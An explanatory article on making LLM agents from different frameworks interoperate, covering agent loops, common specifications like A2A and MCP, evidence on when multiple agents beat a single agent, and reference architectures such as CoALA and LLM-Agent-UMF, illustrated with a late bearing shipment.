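# Making LLM agents from different platforms work together: common specifications and the coordination problems that follow

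## What LLM agents are and why agents from different platforms do not fit together

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions over several steps towards a goal. A plain chatbot only produces text, but an agent can also look up an order, run code or send a request to another company's computers, then read the result and decide what to do next.

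Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library for building agents. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) compares eleven, including LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Each framework has its own way of describing agents and its own message format, so an agent from one usually cannot run on another, and agents from different frameworks usually cannot pass work to each other without extra code. Since 2024, companies and open-source groups have published specifications meant to remove these barriers.

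### The agent loop

Suppose a manufacturer runs a planner agent. A shipment of 400 motor bearings, due on Tuesday, will be a week late, and the assembly line will run out of bearings on Friday. An employee asks the planner to find a replacement.

The planner then works in a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The steps are much the same in other agents:

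1. The program assembles a prompt, which is all the text that the model will read. It contains standing instructions (say, a spending limit), the employee's request and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can ask the program to run. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters it takes.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a final message or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, such as `find_order` with an order number.
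4. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and goes back to step 2. If not, the loop ends.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program determines whether and how to act on it. On the first pass, the planner's model might produce a request for the late order, and on the second, a request for the stock at the company's other plants. On the third, it might stop and produce a question for the employee about how much extra the company will pay.

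In the simplest agent, memory is this growing prompt. Codex resends the whole history with every request. Each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) that it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill that window. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Derouiche and colleagues distinguish this short-term memory from long-term memory, which persists from one session to the next. A record of which suppliers delivered late last year would be long-term memory.

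### What a framework adds

The bare loop is a short program, and most of the work is in building the code around it. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) defines an agent framework as reusable infrastructure that supports workflow orchestration, state management, tool integration and execution control. For the planner, this means code that fixes the order of certain steps, saves progress in case the server restarts, turns ordinary functions into tools, and stops the agent when it keeps repeating the same steps. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, also lists streaming, debugging and deployment as benefits of its framework.

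An agent definition is a file that specifies an agent's model, instructions, tools, inputs, outputs and workflow. A runtime is the software that executes the definition. If the two are kept separate, a team can change the runtime and keep the definition. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) criticizes frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen for mixing them, so that a team with a prototype in a Python notebook has to rewrite the agent before it can run inside a Java service.

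The frameworks also represent agent systems differently. According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), LangGraph models a workflow as a graph, AutoGen organises work through conversations between agents, and CrewAI assigns roles and tasks to members of a "crew". The choice affects what the developer can enforce. In a graph, the developer can write "if the supplier has fewer than 400, try the next one" as a branch that the program always follows. In a crew, the developer might put the same rule in an agent's goal and then have to rely on the model to follow it.

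### Three agents with three owners

The planner cannot solve the problem alone, because it needs bearings from another company and a truck to deliver them. A supplier that stocks the same bearing has a stock agent, and a carrier has a delivery agent. Suppose the manufacturer built its planner on LangGraph, the supplier used CrewAI and the carrier used AutoGen. None of the three companies can read or change the others' code.

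The agents' definitions have little in common. The supplier's agent uses CrewAI, which now recommends one JSONC file per agent (JSON, a common text format for data, with comments allowed). The file must give a role, a goal and a backstory. The carrier's agent is a Python object with a name, a connection to a model, a system message and a list of tools. The planner is a graph in code, whose steps read and write a shared state. A backstory can easily go into the carrier's system message, but the supplier's agent file has no natural place for the branches in the planner's graph.

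Tools from different platforms do not fit together either. The carrier's programmer gives an AutoGen agent a function for finding free delivery slots by wrapping it in a `FunctionTool` object. Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with the Microsoft Agent Framework, where the programmer marks the function with `@tool` and the framework works out the parameters from the code. A LangGraph tool can read the graph's state through an extra argument that the framework supplies, and a function that relies on this argument will not work elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent application to tools and data, is an attempt to give tools a common interface.

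Message formats differ even between Microsoft's own AutoGen and Agent Framework. According to Microsoft's migration guide, an AutoGen text message has a `source` field for the sender, while an Agent Framework message has a `role`, which must be user, assistant, system or tool. A model could probably understand either format, but ordinary code parses the message first, and if that code requires a `source` field that is missing, the request can fail before any model reads it. A converter from AutoGen to Agent Framework also has to choose one of the four roles for a message from `stock_agent`.

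Logging in is another obstacle. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in most frameworks the methods for finding other agents, authenticating and handling credentials are specific to the platform or set up by hand. This is a nuisance within one company, but it may prevent the planner from getting the bearings by Friday. The supplier might issue access keys only to registered customers after a phone call, and the carrier might accept only accounts from its own identity service.

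Suppose the three companies fix all of this. The planner asks whether 400 bearings are available, and the stock agent answers that they are. The supplier uses "available" to mean on the shelf, but another customer has reserved 150 of the bearings. The planner's instructions use "available" to mean that the company can buy and ship the goods today. The carrier's agent reports a truck as available on Thursday because one is driving that route, but nobody has reserved space on it. The line still stops on Friday, even though every message has the right format, because the agents use "available" to mean different things.

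This sort of mismatch is older than LLMs. *Introduction to Message Transformation*, from the Enterprise Integration Patterns catalogue of designs for connecting business software, gives the example of an accounting system and a customer relations system with different notions of a "Customer". Earlier agent languages such as KQML addressed part of the problem by marking each message as a request, a query or a piece of information. An LLM agent has an advantage over both because it can ask what the other side means by "available", but it must first suspect that the two sides may use the word differently.

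### Portability and interoperability

The failures above are failures of portability or interoperability, and agents can have either property without the other. Portability is the ability to run the same agent definition on different frameworks. Interoperability is the ability of separately built agents to exchange work while they are running.

Suppose the carrier decides to replace AutoGen with its successor, which reached version 1.0 on April 2, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). If the carrier has written its delivery agent in a common definition format such as Agent Spec, it can load the same file into the new framework, as long as somebody has built the adapter. Moving the agent this way doesn't help the manufacturer, whose planner still has no address for the delivery agent, no account with the carrier and no agreed way to phrase a booking.

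The supplier's stock agent depends on CrewAI throughout and could not run anywhere else, so it is not portable. It can still interoperate with the planner. The supplier puts it behind a web address that accepts tasks under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent give a task to another and follow its progress. The planner can then send its request, wait and receive an answer without any information about CrewAI.

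For the late shipment, interoperability is the more urgent of the two. Portability matters to each owner separately, when a framework goes out of support or a cheaper one appears. Researchers do not always distinguish the two terms. Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025), in *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, use "interoperability" partly to mean the ability to run one agent definition on several frameworks, so a reader who sees the term in a product description should check which of the two the product offers.

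### Counting converters

The usual argument for a common format is that it requires fewer converters. Suppose developers want to move agent definitions between any two of *n* frameworks. Without a common format, each framework needs a converter to each of the other *n* − 1, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way converters. With a common format, each framework needs only one exporter and one importer, or 2*n* in all. For six frameworks, the totals are 30 and 12. Adding a seventh would require 12 more direct converters, or two more with the common format.

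Enterprise Integration Patterns counts the translators needed for messages between business applications, including the small cases that advocates of a common format tend to skip. Two applications need four translators with a common format and two without one. Three applications need six either way.

The formula also assumes that every agent exchanges messages with every other agent. In the late-shipment case, the planner talks to the stock agent and the delivery agent, but those two never talk to each other. Direct translation then takes four converters, while the common format takes six. A manufacturer with two partners and no plans for more could reasonably write the four. The supplier has more reason to use the common format, because its next customer may use a framework it has never heard of.

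The count leaves out the work that the common format itself requires. *Multiple Canonical Models* (2003), a short essay on integrating large companies' systems, warns that a single model covering everything is hard to build well, and that even a good one is hard for other people to understand because it has to be very large, very abstract or both. The essay recommends several overlapping models that cover only the information applications need to exchange.

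More seriously, the count leaves out the errors a converter can make. A converter can preserve an agent's form but lose its behaviour, and Microsoft's migration guide shows how easily this happens. The code that creates an agent is nearly the same in AutoGen and Agent Framework, and in both it takes a name, a model connection and a list of tools. But by default the AutoGen agent stops after one round of tool calls, while the Agent Framework agent keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer. Suppose the carrier's agent has one tool to find a delivery slot and another to book it. The AutoGen version looks up the slot and stops, perhaps so that a clerk can confirm. The converted version may go on to book the truck without stopping.

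Another difference is that the AutoGen agent keeps the conversation history between calls, while the Agent Framework agent starts afresh on each call unless the caller passes in a session object that holds the history. Suppose the planner asks whether there is room on Thursday's truck, is told that there is, and replies "book it". Without the session, the converted agent receives only those two words.

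Some agent behaviour is not recorded in any definition file, so a converter cannot copy it. CrewAI stops a task with an error once an agent has called the same tool with the same arguments and received the same result five times in one run. No setting changes this limit, and CrewAI extended the rule to all its agents only in release 1.15.29. An agent that keeps checking whether a delivery has reached the warehouse would fail at the fifth identical result. In a framework without such a rule, the same agent might keep checking all night and run up a bill. By default, CrewAI also summarises the earlier conversation when a request exceeds the model's context window. According to its documentation, a summary can lose exact quotes, so it could also lose details such as a part number.

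The effect of such differences varies with the task, but it can be large. When Amini and colleagues ran one question-answering agent on four frameworks with the same model, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 54.9% to 82.3%. So a buyer who hears that an agent "runs on" four frameworks knows that it starts on all four, but would still need to test how well it performs on each.

### What can be standardised

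No single specification covers all of these gaps, and a specification's name is a poor guide to which gap it addresses. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, counted three specifications abbreviated to ACP. One carries messages between agents, one connects coding agents to programmers' editors and one handles purchases. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) proposes four building blocks (messaging, interaction, state management and discovery), all for agents that are already running. Someone who also wants to move agents between frameworks needs a longer list. It is easier to sort the candidates by the question each one answers, as below. None of the five settles what "available" means, so the three companies still have to agree on that themselves.

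| What to standardise | Question it answers | In the late-shipment case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal parts | What components does an agent have, and what does each one do? | Which part of the planner holds the spending limit? |
| Agent definition | How can one file describe an agent for several frameworks? | Can the carrier leave AutoGen without rewriting its agent? |
| Tool access | How does an agent call a function or read a data source? | How does the stock agent query the warehouse database? |
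| Discovery and task exchange | How does one agent find another, give it a task and follow the progress? | How does the planner find the delivery agent and learn that the booking went through? |
| Identity | Who is asking, and what may they do? | How does the supplier know that the planner may order 400 bearings for the manufacturer? |

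## Deciding whether a task needs more than one agent

A team that wants to combine agents should first check whether a single agent with many tools would be enough. If the manufacturer's planner could search the supplier's warehouse database and the carrier's timetable itself, one model would read every result and make every decision with the whole history in its prompt. With several agents, each model has its own prompt and learns what the others found only through messages. Separate prompts let the agents hold more text in total and work at the same time, but a message leaves out most of what was in its sender's prompt.

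### Four arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four arrangements of several agents:

- Independent: the agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs. In this study, that step doesn't compare the answers or take a vote.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task among the other agents, checks their results and combines them. The workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator.
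- Decentralised: every agent can send messages to every other, and they debate for several rounds to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, but the workers can also send each other some messages directly.

The late-shipment case is centralised, with the planner as the orchestrator. If the stock agent could tell the delivery agent directly which loading dock to use, the arrangement would be hybrid.

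### Gains on divisible tasks, losses on sequential ones

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which GPT-5 was the strongest, and gave every arrangement the same tools and task prompts. Most teams had three workers. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

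| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent succeeds | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
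| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9%) and Workbench (+6%). The mean effect of using several agents, across all benchmarks and arrangements, was −0.3%, but this average is little help in deciding whether a particular task needs more than one agent.

The traces cover the two extreme cases. In the first, a finance question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and then kept searching for five more turns without covering enough ground. In the centralised team, one agent read regulatory news, another read filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none of them had to wait for the others. The second case, PlanCraft, is different because each move changes what the next move can be. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving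 the materials and crafting the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did work that the task needed.

Kim and colleagues also argue that once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse, because there is little left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. SWE-bench Verified fits this rule, but two other benchmarks do not fit it well. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent was well below 45% and the centralised team still lost 19%. On Workbench, the single agent was well above 45% and the decentralised team still gained. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The term that holds up in both robustness checks is the single agent's score, which mainly shows that tasks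 that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The 45% threshold comes from the interaction between that score and the number of agents, which has a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The threshold is a reasonable first guess, but not a sufficient reason to reject a design.

The budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens, at a mean of 4,800 per trial, so that a team could not win just by computing more. But according to their appendix, a single agent could run at most 10 iterations, while a centralised team could run up to 45 (three workers with three iterations each, over up to five rounds). On average, centralised teams took 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Some of the gain on finance may therefore come from extra work. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to dismiss, since the teams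 did worse despite taking more turns.

The study's best-known figures are for error amplification. Relative to 1.0 for a single agent, Kim and colleagues put it at 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These figures come from an analysis of tokens in the traces and estimate the extra work caused by failures between agents, not the number of wrong answers. Teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, so if one agent fails 50 tasks in 100, a team would fail roughly 55 to 65. The ranking is plausible, because an orchestrator can check a result before using it and independent agents have no such check. However, the amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict success once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

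To check their results on newer models, Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. This fits the idea that weaker single agents have more to gain. The study's formula for choosing an arrangement had picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases from the original experiments, but for all three new models it picked hybrid, which was never the best.

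### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the Research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its prompt, because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents that search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent either creates more subagents or finishes, and a final agent matches the claims to sources. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the multi-agent system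 divided the work and found the answers.

In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, which gu-log (2026) summarises, puts the multiple at 3 to 10 for equivalent tasks. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. This suggests that subagents help largely because they let a system use more tokens than one context window can hold. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both the multi-agent arrangement and the larger token budget.

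Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's figure that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with running subagents one after another. But according to gu-log, the January guide warns that a team usually takes longer overall than a single agent, and that the main benefit of parallel work is thoroughness.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposing post, "Don't Build Multi-Agents", by its co-founder Walden Yan. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares passing work between agents to a game of telephone. In its example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one agent draws the scenery and another makes the bird. If neither sees the other's work, the two parts may not match even though each agent followed its instructions. According to the notes in *Cognition / Devin*, Yan's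 first principle is to share full traces between agents, not only individual messages. His second is that actions carry implicit decisions, for example about style or how to handle an unusual case, and these can conflict when several agents write at once.

The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest because they discuss different tasks. Searching for one company's board members doesn't affect the search for another's, and a subagent can discard most of what it reads. But two halves of a program have to fit together, so a choice in one constrains the other. Anthropic likewise writes that multi-agent systems suit tasks with many parallel parts, and that most coding tasks have fewer of these than research does. Comparing the posts, LangChain notes that Anthropic's team had also put a lot of effort into giving each agent the right context.

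Ten months after the first post, Cognition changed its position, writing that "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents can read, criticise and advise, but only one changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the main example, in which one Devin agent writes code and a separate one reviews it. The reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), and 58% of them are severe. It deliberately starts without the writer's history because, after hours of work, the writer's prompt is full of old material that makes the model less accurate. This seems to contradict Yan's first principle, but the writer still has the user's instructions and decides which of the reported bugs to fix. These are Cognition's own figures, and they don't show how many bugs the writer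 would catch if it reviewed its own code.

### Comparisons at equal cost

If a team uses four times as many tokens, the fair comparison is with a single agent that also gets four times as many. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this comparison for questions that require several linked facts. They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from that context. Because *M* comes from *C*, it cannot contain more information about the answer:

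*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This result is known as the data processing inequality. It holds here because an agent with the full context could write the same messages to itself and act on them as the team would, so its best possible error rate is at least as low as the team's.

The argument assumes that a model uses all of its context well, but real models don't. They can miss relevant facts in a long or noisy prompt, so a team that filters the material may do better than one agent that has all of it. For this reason, Anthropic's guide, as gu-log reports it, recommends a separate agent for tasks such as looking up a customer's order history. The lookup might return over 2,000 tokens, of which the main agent needs 50 to 100.

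Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, using Qwen3, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, and counted only the tokens spent on intermediate reasoning. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a debate between agents averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but that budget leaves almost no room for reasoning. The questions did not require the agents to act on anything, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks with tools.

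*PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from several studies that matched budgets or audited costs. In its analysis of results from Jwalapuram and colleagues, multi-agent systems beat a single run of one model in 42% of comparisons, but they beat self-consistency, which runs one model several times and takes the most common answer, in only 25%. On average they scored 4.1 percentage points below self-consistency. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the multi-agent systems, because the original study reports only the best score for each single-model baseline. *PACE* also reports one exception at comparable compute, in which two multi-agent methods beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

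More agents also cost more in total, even when each uses fewer tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that web development agents used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, but the total, which the customer pays for, kept rising as teams grew. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, from 7.2 for one agent to about 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude that when more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each has too little left for reasoning. In their own tests, however, one of the weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents.

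### A decision procedure

The evidence supports starting with one agent and adding others for a specific reason. A team could go through these steps:

1. Build a single agent and measure it on real tasks. Some apparent reasons for a second agent have cheaper remedies. gu-log reports the case of an agent with over 40 tools that kept choosing the wrong ones, until its developers split it into specialists with 8 to 10 tools each. But the same guide describes a search function that loads tools only when the agent needs them, which can cut token use by up to 85% and also improves tool selection.
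2. Check whether parts of the work have different owners or need different permissions. If so, separate them there, whatever the benchmarks show. An agent that reads emails from strangers, for instance, should not also be able to make payments.
3. For the rest, write down what each part needs to know from the others while it is running. If the answer is "almost nothing", the parts can run separately. If they need constant updates, keep them together.
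4. Estimate whether the gain covers the extra cost, including the cost of checking.

For step 3, the guide recommends dividing the work by context, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. gu-log reports that when Anthropic tried dividing work by job title, such as planner, writer and tester, the subagents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. A separate agent can still do an independent check at the end, because a checker needs only the result and the criteria. The criteria have to be specific. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a checker told only to decide whether the output is good will approve almost anything.

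Step 4 is simple arithmetic. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates of one agent and of the team, and let *V* be the value of a success. The team is worth it if

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *V* > extra tokens + extra checking,

with everything in the same currency. Suppose a correct financial analysis is worth $20, one agent costs $1 per attempt and a team costs $4. With the success rates from Finance Agent, the gain is worth 0.282 × $20, or $5.64. After $3 for the extra tokens, $2.64 remains for checking. If the analysis is worth only $10, the gain is $2.82 and the team loses money before anyone has checked anything. And if wrong answers do damage, *V* should include the damage that a success avoids. Before choosing the team, the developers should also try spending the same $4 on a better model or on several runs of the single agent.

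If several agents still look worthwhile, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents in most cases. If the agents need each other's findings as they work, it suggests a store that all of them can read and write.

### The late shipment

The late shipment suits a single agent if we consider only the work involved. The planner can't book a truck until it has found which warehouse has the bearings, and it shouldn't order the bearings until it has confirmed that a truck can deliver them before the line stops on Friday. Each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft. A single agent with access to all the systems would also find the 150 reserved bearings more easily, since it could check reservations as well as the stock count.

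But the supplier won't give a customer's agent that access, because the database also contains other customers' orders and prices. The carrier has similar reasons to protect its booking system. By step 2, then, the task needs more than one agent. Tran and Kiela's argument does not apply here, because it assumes a single agent with the full context. The planner never has the supplier's data, so the stock agent's messages give it information it could not get by thinking for longer.

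Working with another company doesn't always require an agent on its side. The supplier could offer a plain tool that the planner calls with a part number to get the unreserved stock. For a question this predictable, a tool would be cheaper and easier to test. An agent is more useful when the request is hard to predict, for instance if the planner asks for 250 bearings today and the other 150 on Thursday morning. Here the supplier and the carrier have chosen to offer agents, so the manufacturer has to work with them.

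The company can still decide how many of its own agents to run. With one supplier and one carrier, the planner is enough. If the planner had to search the catalogues of 30 suppliers, it could give the searches to subagents, because no search depends on another. Each subagent would return only a price and a delivery date. Only the planner should place orders, though, because if two subagents each bought the 400 bearings the company needed, it would end up with 800.

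The planner has less control than the orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' experiments. It can't rewrite the stock agent's instructions, and neither partner is likely to share the full traces that Yan recommends sharing. Each request therefore has to include the context the other agent lacks: the part number, the quantity, the delivery deadline and the requirement that the goods be unreserved. The manufacturer also has to budget for checking the replies, for example by having an employee confirm the stock and the truck before the planner commits to either.

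## Dividing an agent into standard parts

The manufacturer can't change the stock agent or the delivery agent, but its engineers have to maintain the planner. They might want to improve its records of past suppliers, or give it a newer model, without rewriting the rest. A reference architecture should make this easier. It is a general design that names the parts of a type of system and defines what each one does. If two agents follow the same one, engineers can compare them part by part, and may be able to move a part from one to the other.

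### CoALA

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) bases its design, CoALA, on an older branch of AI. In the 1970s, researchers modelled human problem solving with production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. A thermostat could have the rule "if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace". Later systems such as Soar added several kinds of memory and a procedure for choosing among the rules that apply. But people had to write many of the rules in advance, and the systems worked only in domains that logic could describe.

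Sumers and colleagues argue that an LLM resembles a very large production system, which is a set of rules for rewriting one string of symbols as another. An LLM rewrites a prompt *X* as *XY*, drawing the continuation *Y* from a probability distribution *P*(*Y* | *X*). People don't have to write an LLM's rules by hand, but they can't read them either. If the analogy holds, the memories and control procedures that researchers built for production systems should also be useful for LLMs.

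CoALA has four kinds of memory:

- Working memory holds what the agent needs now, such as the order number, the deadline and the stock agent's last reply. It lasts between calls to the model, and the program builds each prompt from part of it.
- Episodic memory holds past events, such as a delivery that arrived nine days late last December.
- Semantic memory holds facts, such as which bearings are interchangeable.
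- Procedural memory holds the agent's skills, in its code and in the weights of its model.

The agent's actions are either external or internal. External actions, such as sending a request to the carrier, affect or observe the world outside the agent. Internal actions work on memory. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the LLM to produce new content from working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory.

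A decision cycle combines these parts. The agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose actions, evaluates them and selects one. It executes that action, observes the result and starts again. The planner might propose two suppliers, compare their delivery dates and send a request to the faster one. Many agents skip some of these stages. ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, proposes one action and executes it without evaluating alternatives.

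CoALA also helps engineers decide what an agent may change. For a shop assistant, Sumers and colleagues suggest write access to the record of customers' purchases, but not to the inventory or the agent's own code. They consider changes to procedural memory, which includes the agent's code, especially risky because they can introduce bugs or subvert the designers' intentions. The planner could reasonably have the same limits.

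### LLM-Agent-UMF

Ben Hassouna, Chaari and Belhaj (2024), in *LLM-Agent-UMF*, approach the problem as software engineers. An earlier survey had divided agents into profile, memory, planning and action modules, but left it unclear whether the LLM and the tools were part of the agent. Ben Hassouna and colleagues separate the LLM and the tools from the program that coordinates them, which they call the core-agent. The core-agent can have five modules:

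- Planning breaks the task into steps and chooses between possible plans.
- Memory stores information that the agent can both read and write.
- Profile sets the LLM's role, for example through a prompt or a small fine-tuned add-on.
- Action carries out the steps by calling tools and consulting data sources.
- Security checks what goes into the LLM, what comes out, and what data the agent sends to outside services.

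An active core-agent manages the work and can have all five modules. A passive core-agent has only the action and security modules and carries out calls that an LLM or an active core-agent requests. Ben Hassouna and colleagues recommend one active core-agent with many passive ones. Passive core-agents are easy to add, but several active ones may need an algorithm to elect a leader.

A program can be hard to classify as active or passive. In the basic agent loop, the model makes every decision, which suggests a passive core-agent. But passive core-agents keep no state, and the program in the loop stores the history and resends it with every call. Ben Hassouna and colleagues faced a similar case in GPT4Tools, a system that lets an LLM use image models. They classed it as active because it has to manage several steps, even though they define active core-agents by their managing role and found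 no such role in GPT4Tools. The planner is easier to classify as active because its graph enforces branches and saves progress.

### The planner in both schemes

| Part of the planner | CoALA | LLM-Agent-UMF |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM | Procedural memory | Outside the core-agent |
| Standing instructions | Procedural memory | Profile |
| Branches in the graph | Decision procedure | Planning |
| Current order and replies | Working memory | Short-term memory |
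| Past late deliveries | Episodic memory | Long-term memory |
| Read-only parts catalogue | Semantic memory or environment | Action |
| Spending limit | No separate part | Security |
| Request to the stock agent | External action | Action |

The catalogue is the hardest part to place. Ben Hassouna and colleagues assign it to the action module because the agent cannot write to it. Sumers and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent controls the data. By that test, Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can edit it, but a private copy that only the agent can edit is memory. The planner's catalogue would also be part of the environment. Yet Sumers and colleagues place the inventory in their own shop assistant's semantic memory, even though the assistant cannot update it. Two teams that agree to "replace the memory module" could therefore disagree about whether that includes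 the catalogue.

The spending limit shows why the choice of scheme can matter. The limit is currently a sentence in the planner's standing instructions, which the model could ignore. LLM-Agent-UMF includes a security module, and CoALA has no equivalent. An engineer working from LLM-Agent-UMF would look for the limit in that module, find nothing there, and probably add code that blocks any order above the limit.

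Some parts of the planner fit neither scheme well. One is the code that resumes an order after the server crashes, since Ben Hassouna and colleagues left recovery for future research. The trace that an auditor would read after a bad purchase resembles episodic memory, but the agent must not be able to edit it. The order's status is also hard to place, because the supplier holds part of it and can change it while the planner isn't running.

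### Evidence and later use

Neither paper measured whether agents built to its scheme work better. Sumers and colleagues used CoALA to classify five existing agents. One of them, the Minecraft agent Voyager, writes small programs for skills such as making a stone sword and stores the ones that work. In experiments, Voyager did better with this library of programs than without it. That result supports storing skills, but a developer can do that without adopting CoALA.

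Ben Hassouna and colleagues classified 13 systems and designed five new agents from their parts, but built none of them. They evaluated the designs with Ben Hassouna's own method, and they guessed at ChatGPT's internal structure from its behaviour. Their most useful finding is that seven of the nine tool-using agents they studied had no adequate protection for private data. This suggests that a standard list of parts works well as a checklist, but it does not show that the parts are interchangeable.

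*MAPLE* (2026) still uses CoALA's memory types as a taxonomy and proposes separate sub-agents for memory, learning and personalisation. *Unified Mind Model* (2025) instead divides the agent according to Global Workspace Theory, in which specialised modules work in parallel and a central one combines their information. Papers also define the same terms differently. In CoALA, semantic memory holds facts, but Derouiche and colleagues define it as a store of past reasoning paths and decisions. By their definitions, none of the 11 frameworks they compared supported semantic, procedural and episodic memory together.

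The core-agent seems to have had less influence. *Large Model Based Agents* (2024), from the same month as LLM-Agent-UMF, has a nearly identical list of modules, with "interaction" in place of "profile". A year later, *From Language to Action* (2025) described profile, memory, planning and action as a widely adopted architecture. This is the earlier survey's list, with no security module. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* lists the core capabilities as planning, memory, tool use and action execution. Researchers broadly agree on planning, memory and action, but not on the boundaries between them.

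### Layers between agents

Both schemes mainly describe the inside of one agent. Researchers often describe the messages between agents in layers, an idea borrowed from computer networks. Each network layer does one job and uses the layer below through a fixed interface, so an email program works the same way over Wi-Fi or a cable. Du and colleagues say layering is one reason the Internet could grow from a few computers to billions of devices.

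The standard OSI model has seven layers, from physical signals at the bottom to applications at the top. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, treat recent versions of HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, as layer 7 and propose two more above it. Layer 8, for communication, standardises the sender and receiver fields, the purpose of a message (such as a request or a refusal) and the expected sequence of replies. MCP and A2A already cover much of this. Layer 9 deals with what the content means, and works in four steps:

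1. The two agents' semantic layers exchange lists of the contexts they support. A context is a machine-readable file that defines the tasks and terms of a domain, such as supply chains.
2. They agree on one context and lock it for the conversation.
3. The sender's layer matches the content of each message to the definitions in the context.
4. The receiver's layer checks the content. If something is undefined or has several meanings, the layers settle it before the main task goes ahead.

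For the late shipment, a context could require every stock reply to give reserved and unreserved quantities separately, if the companies had first agreed on that definition.

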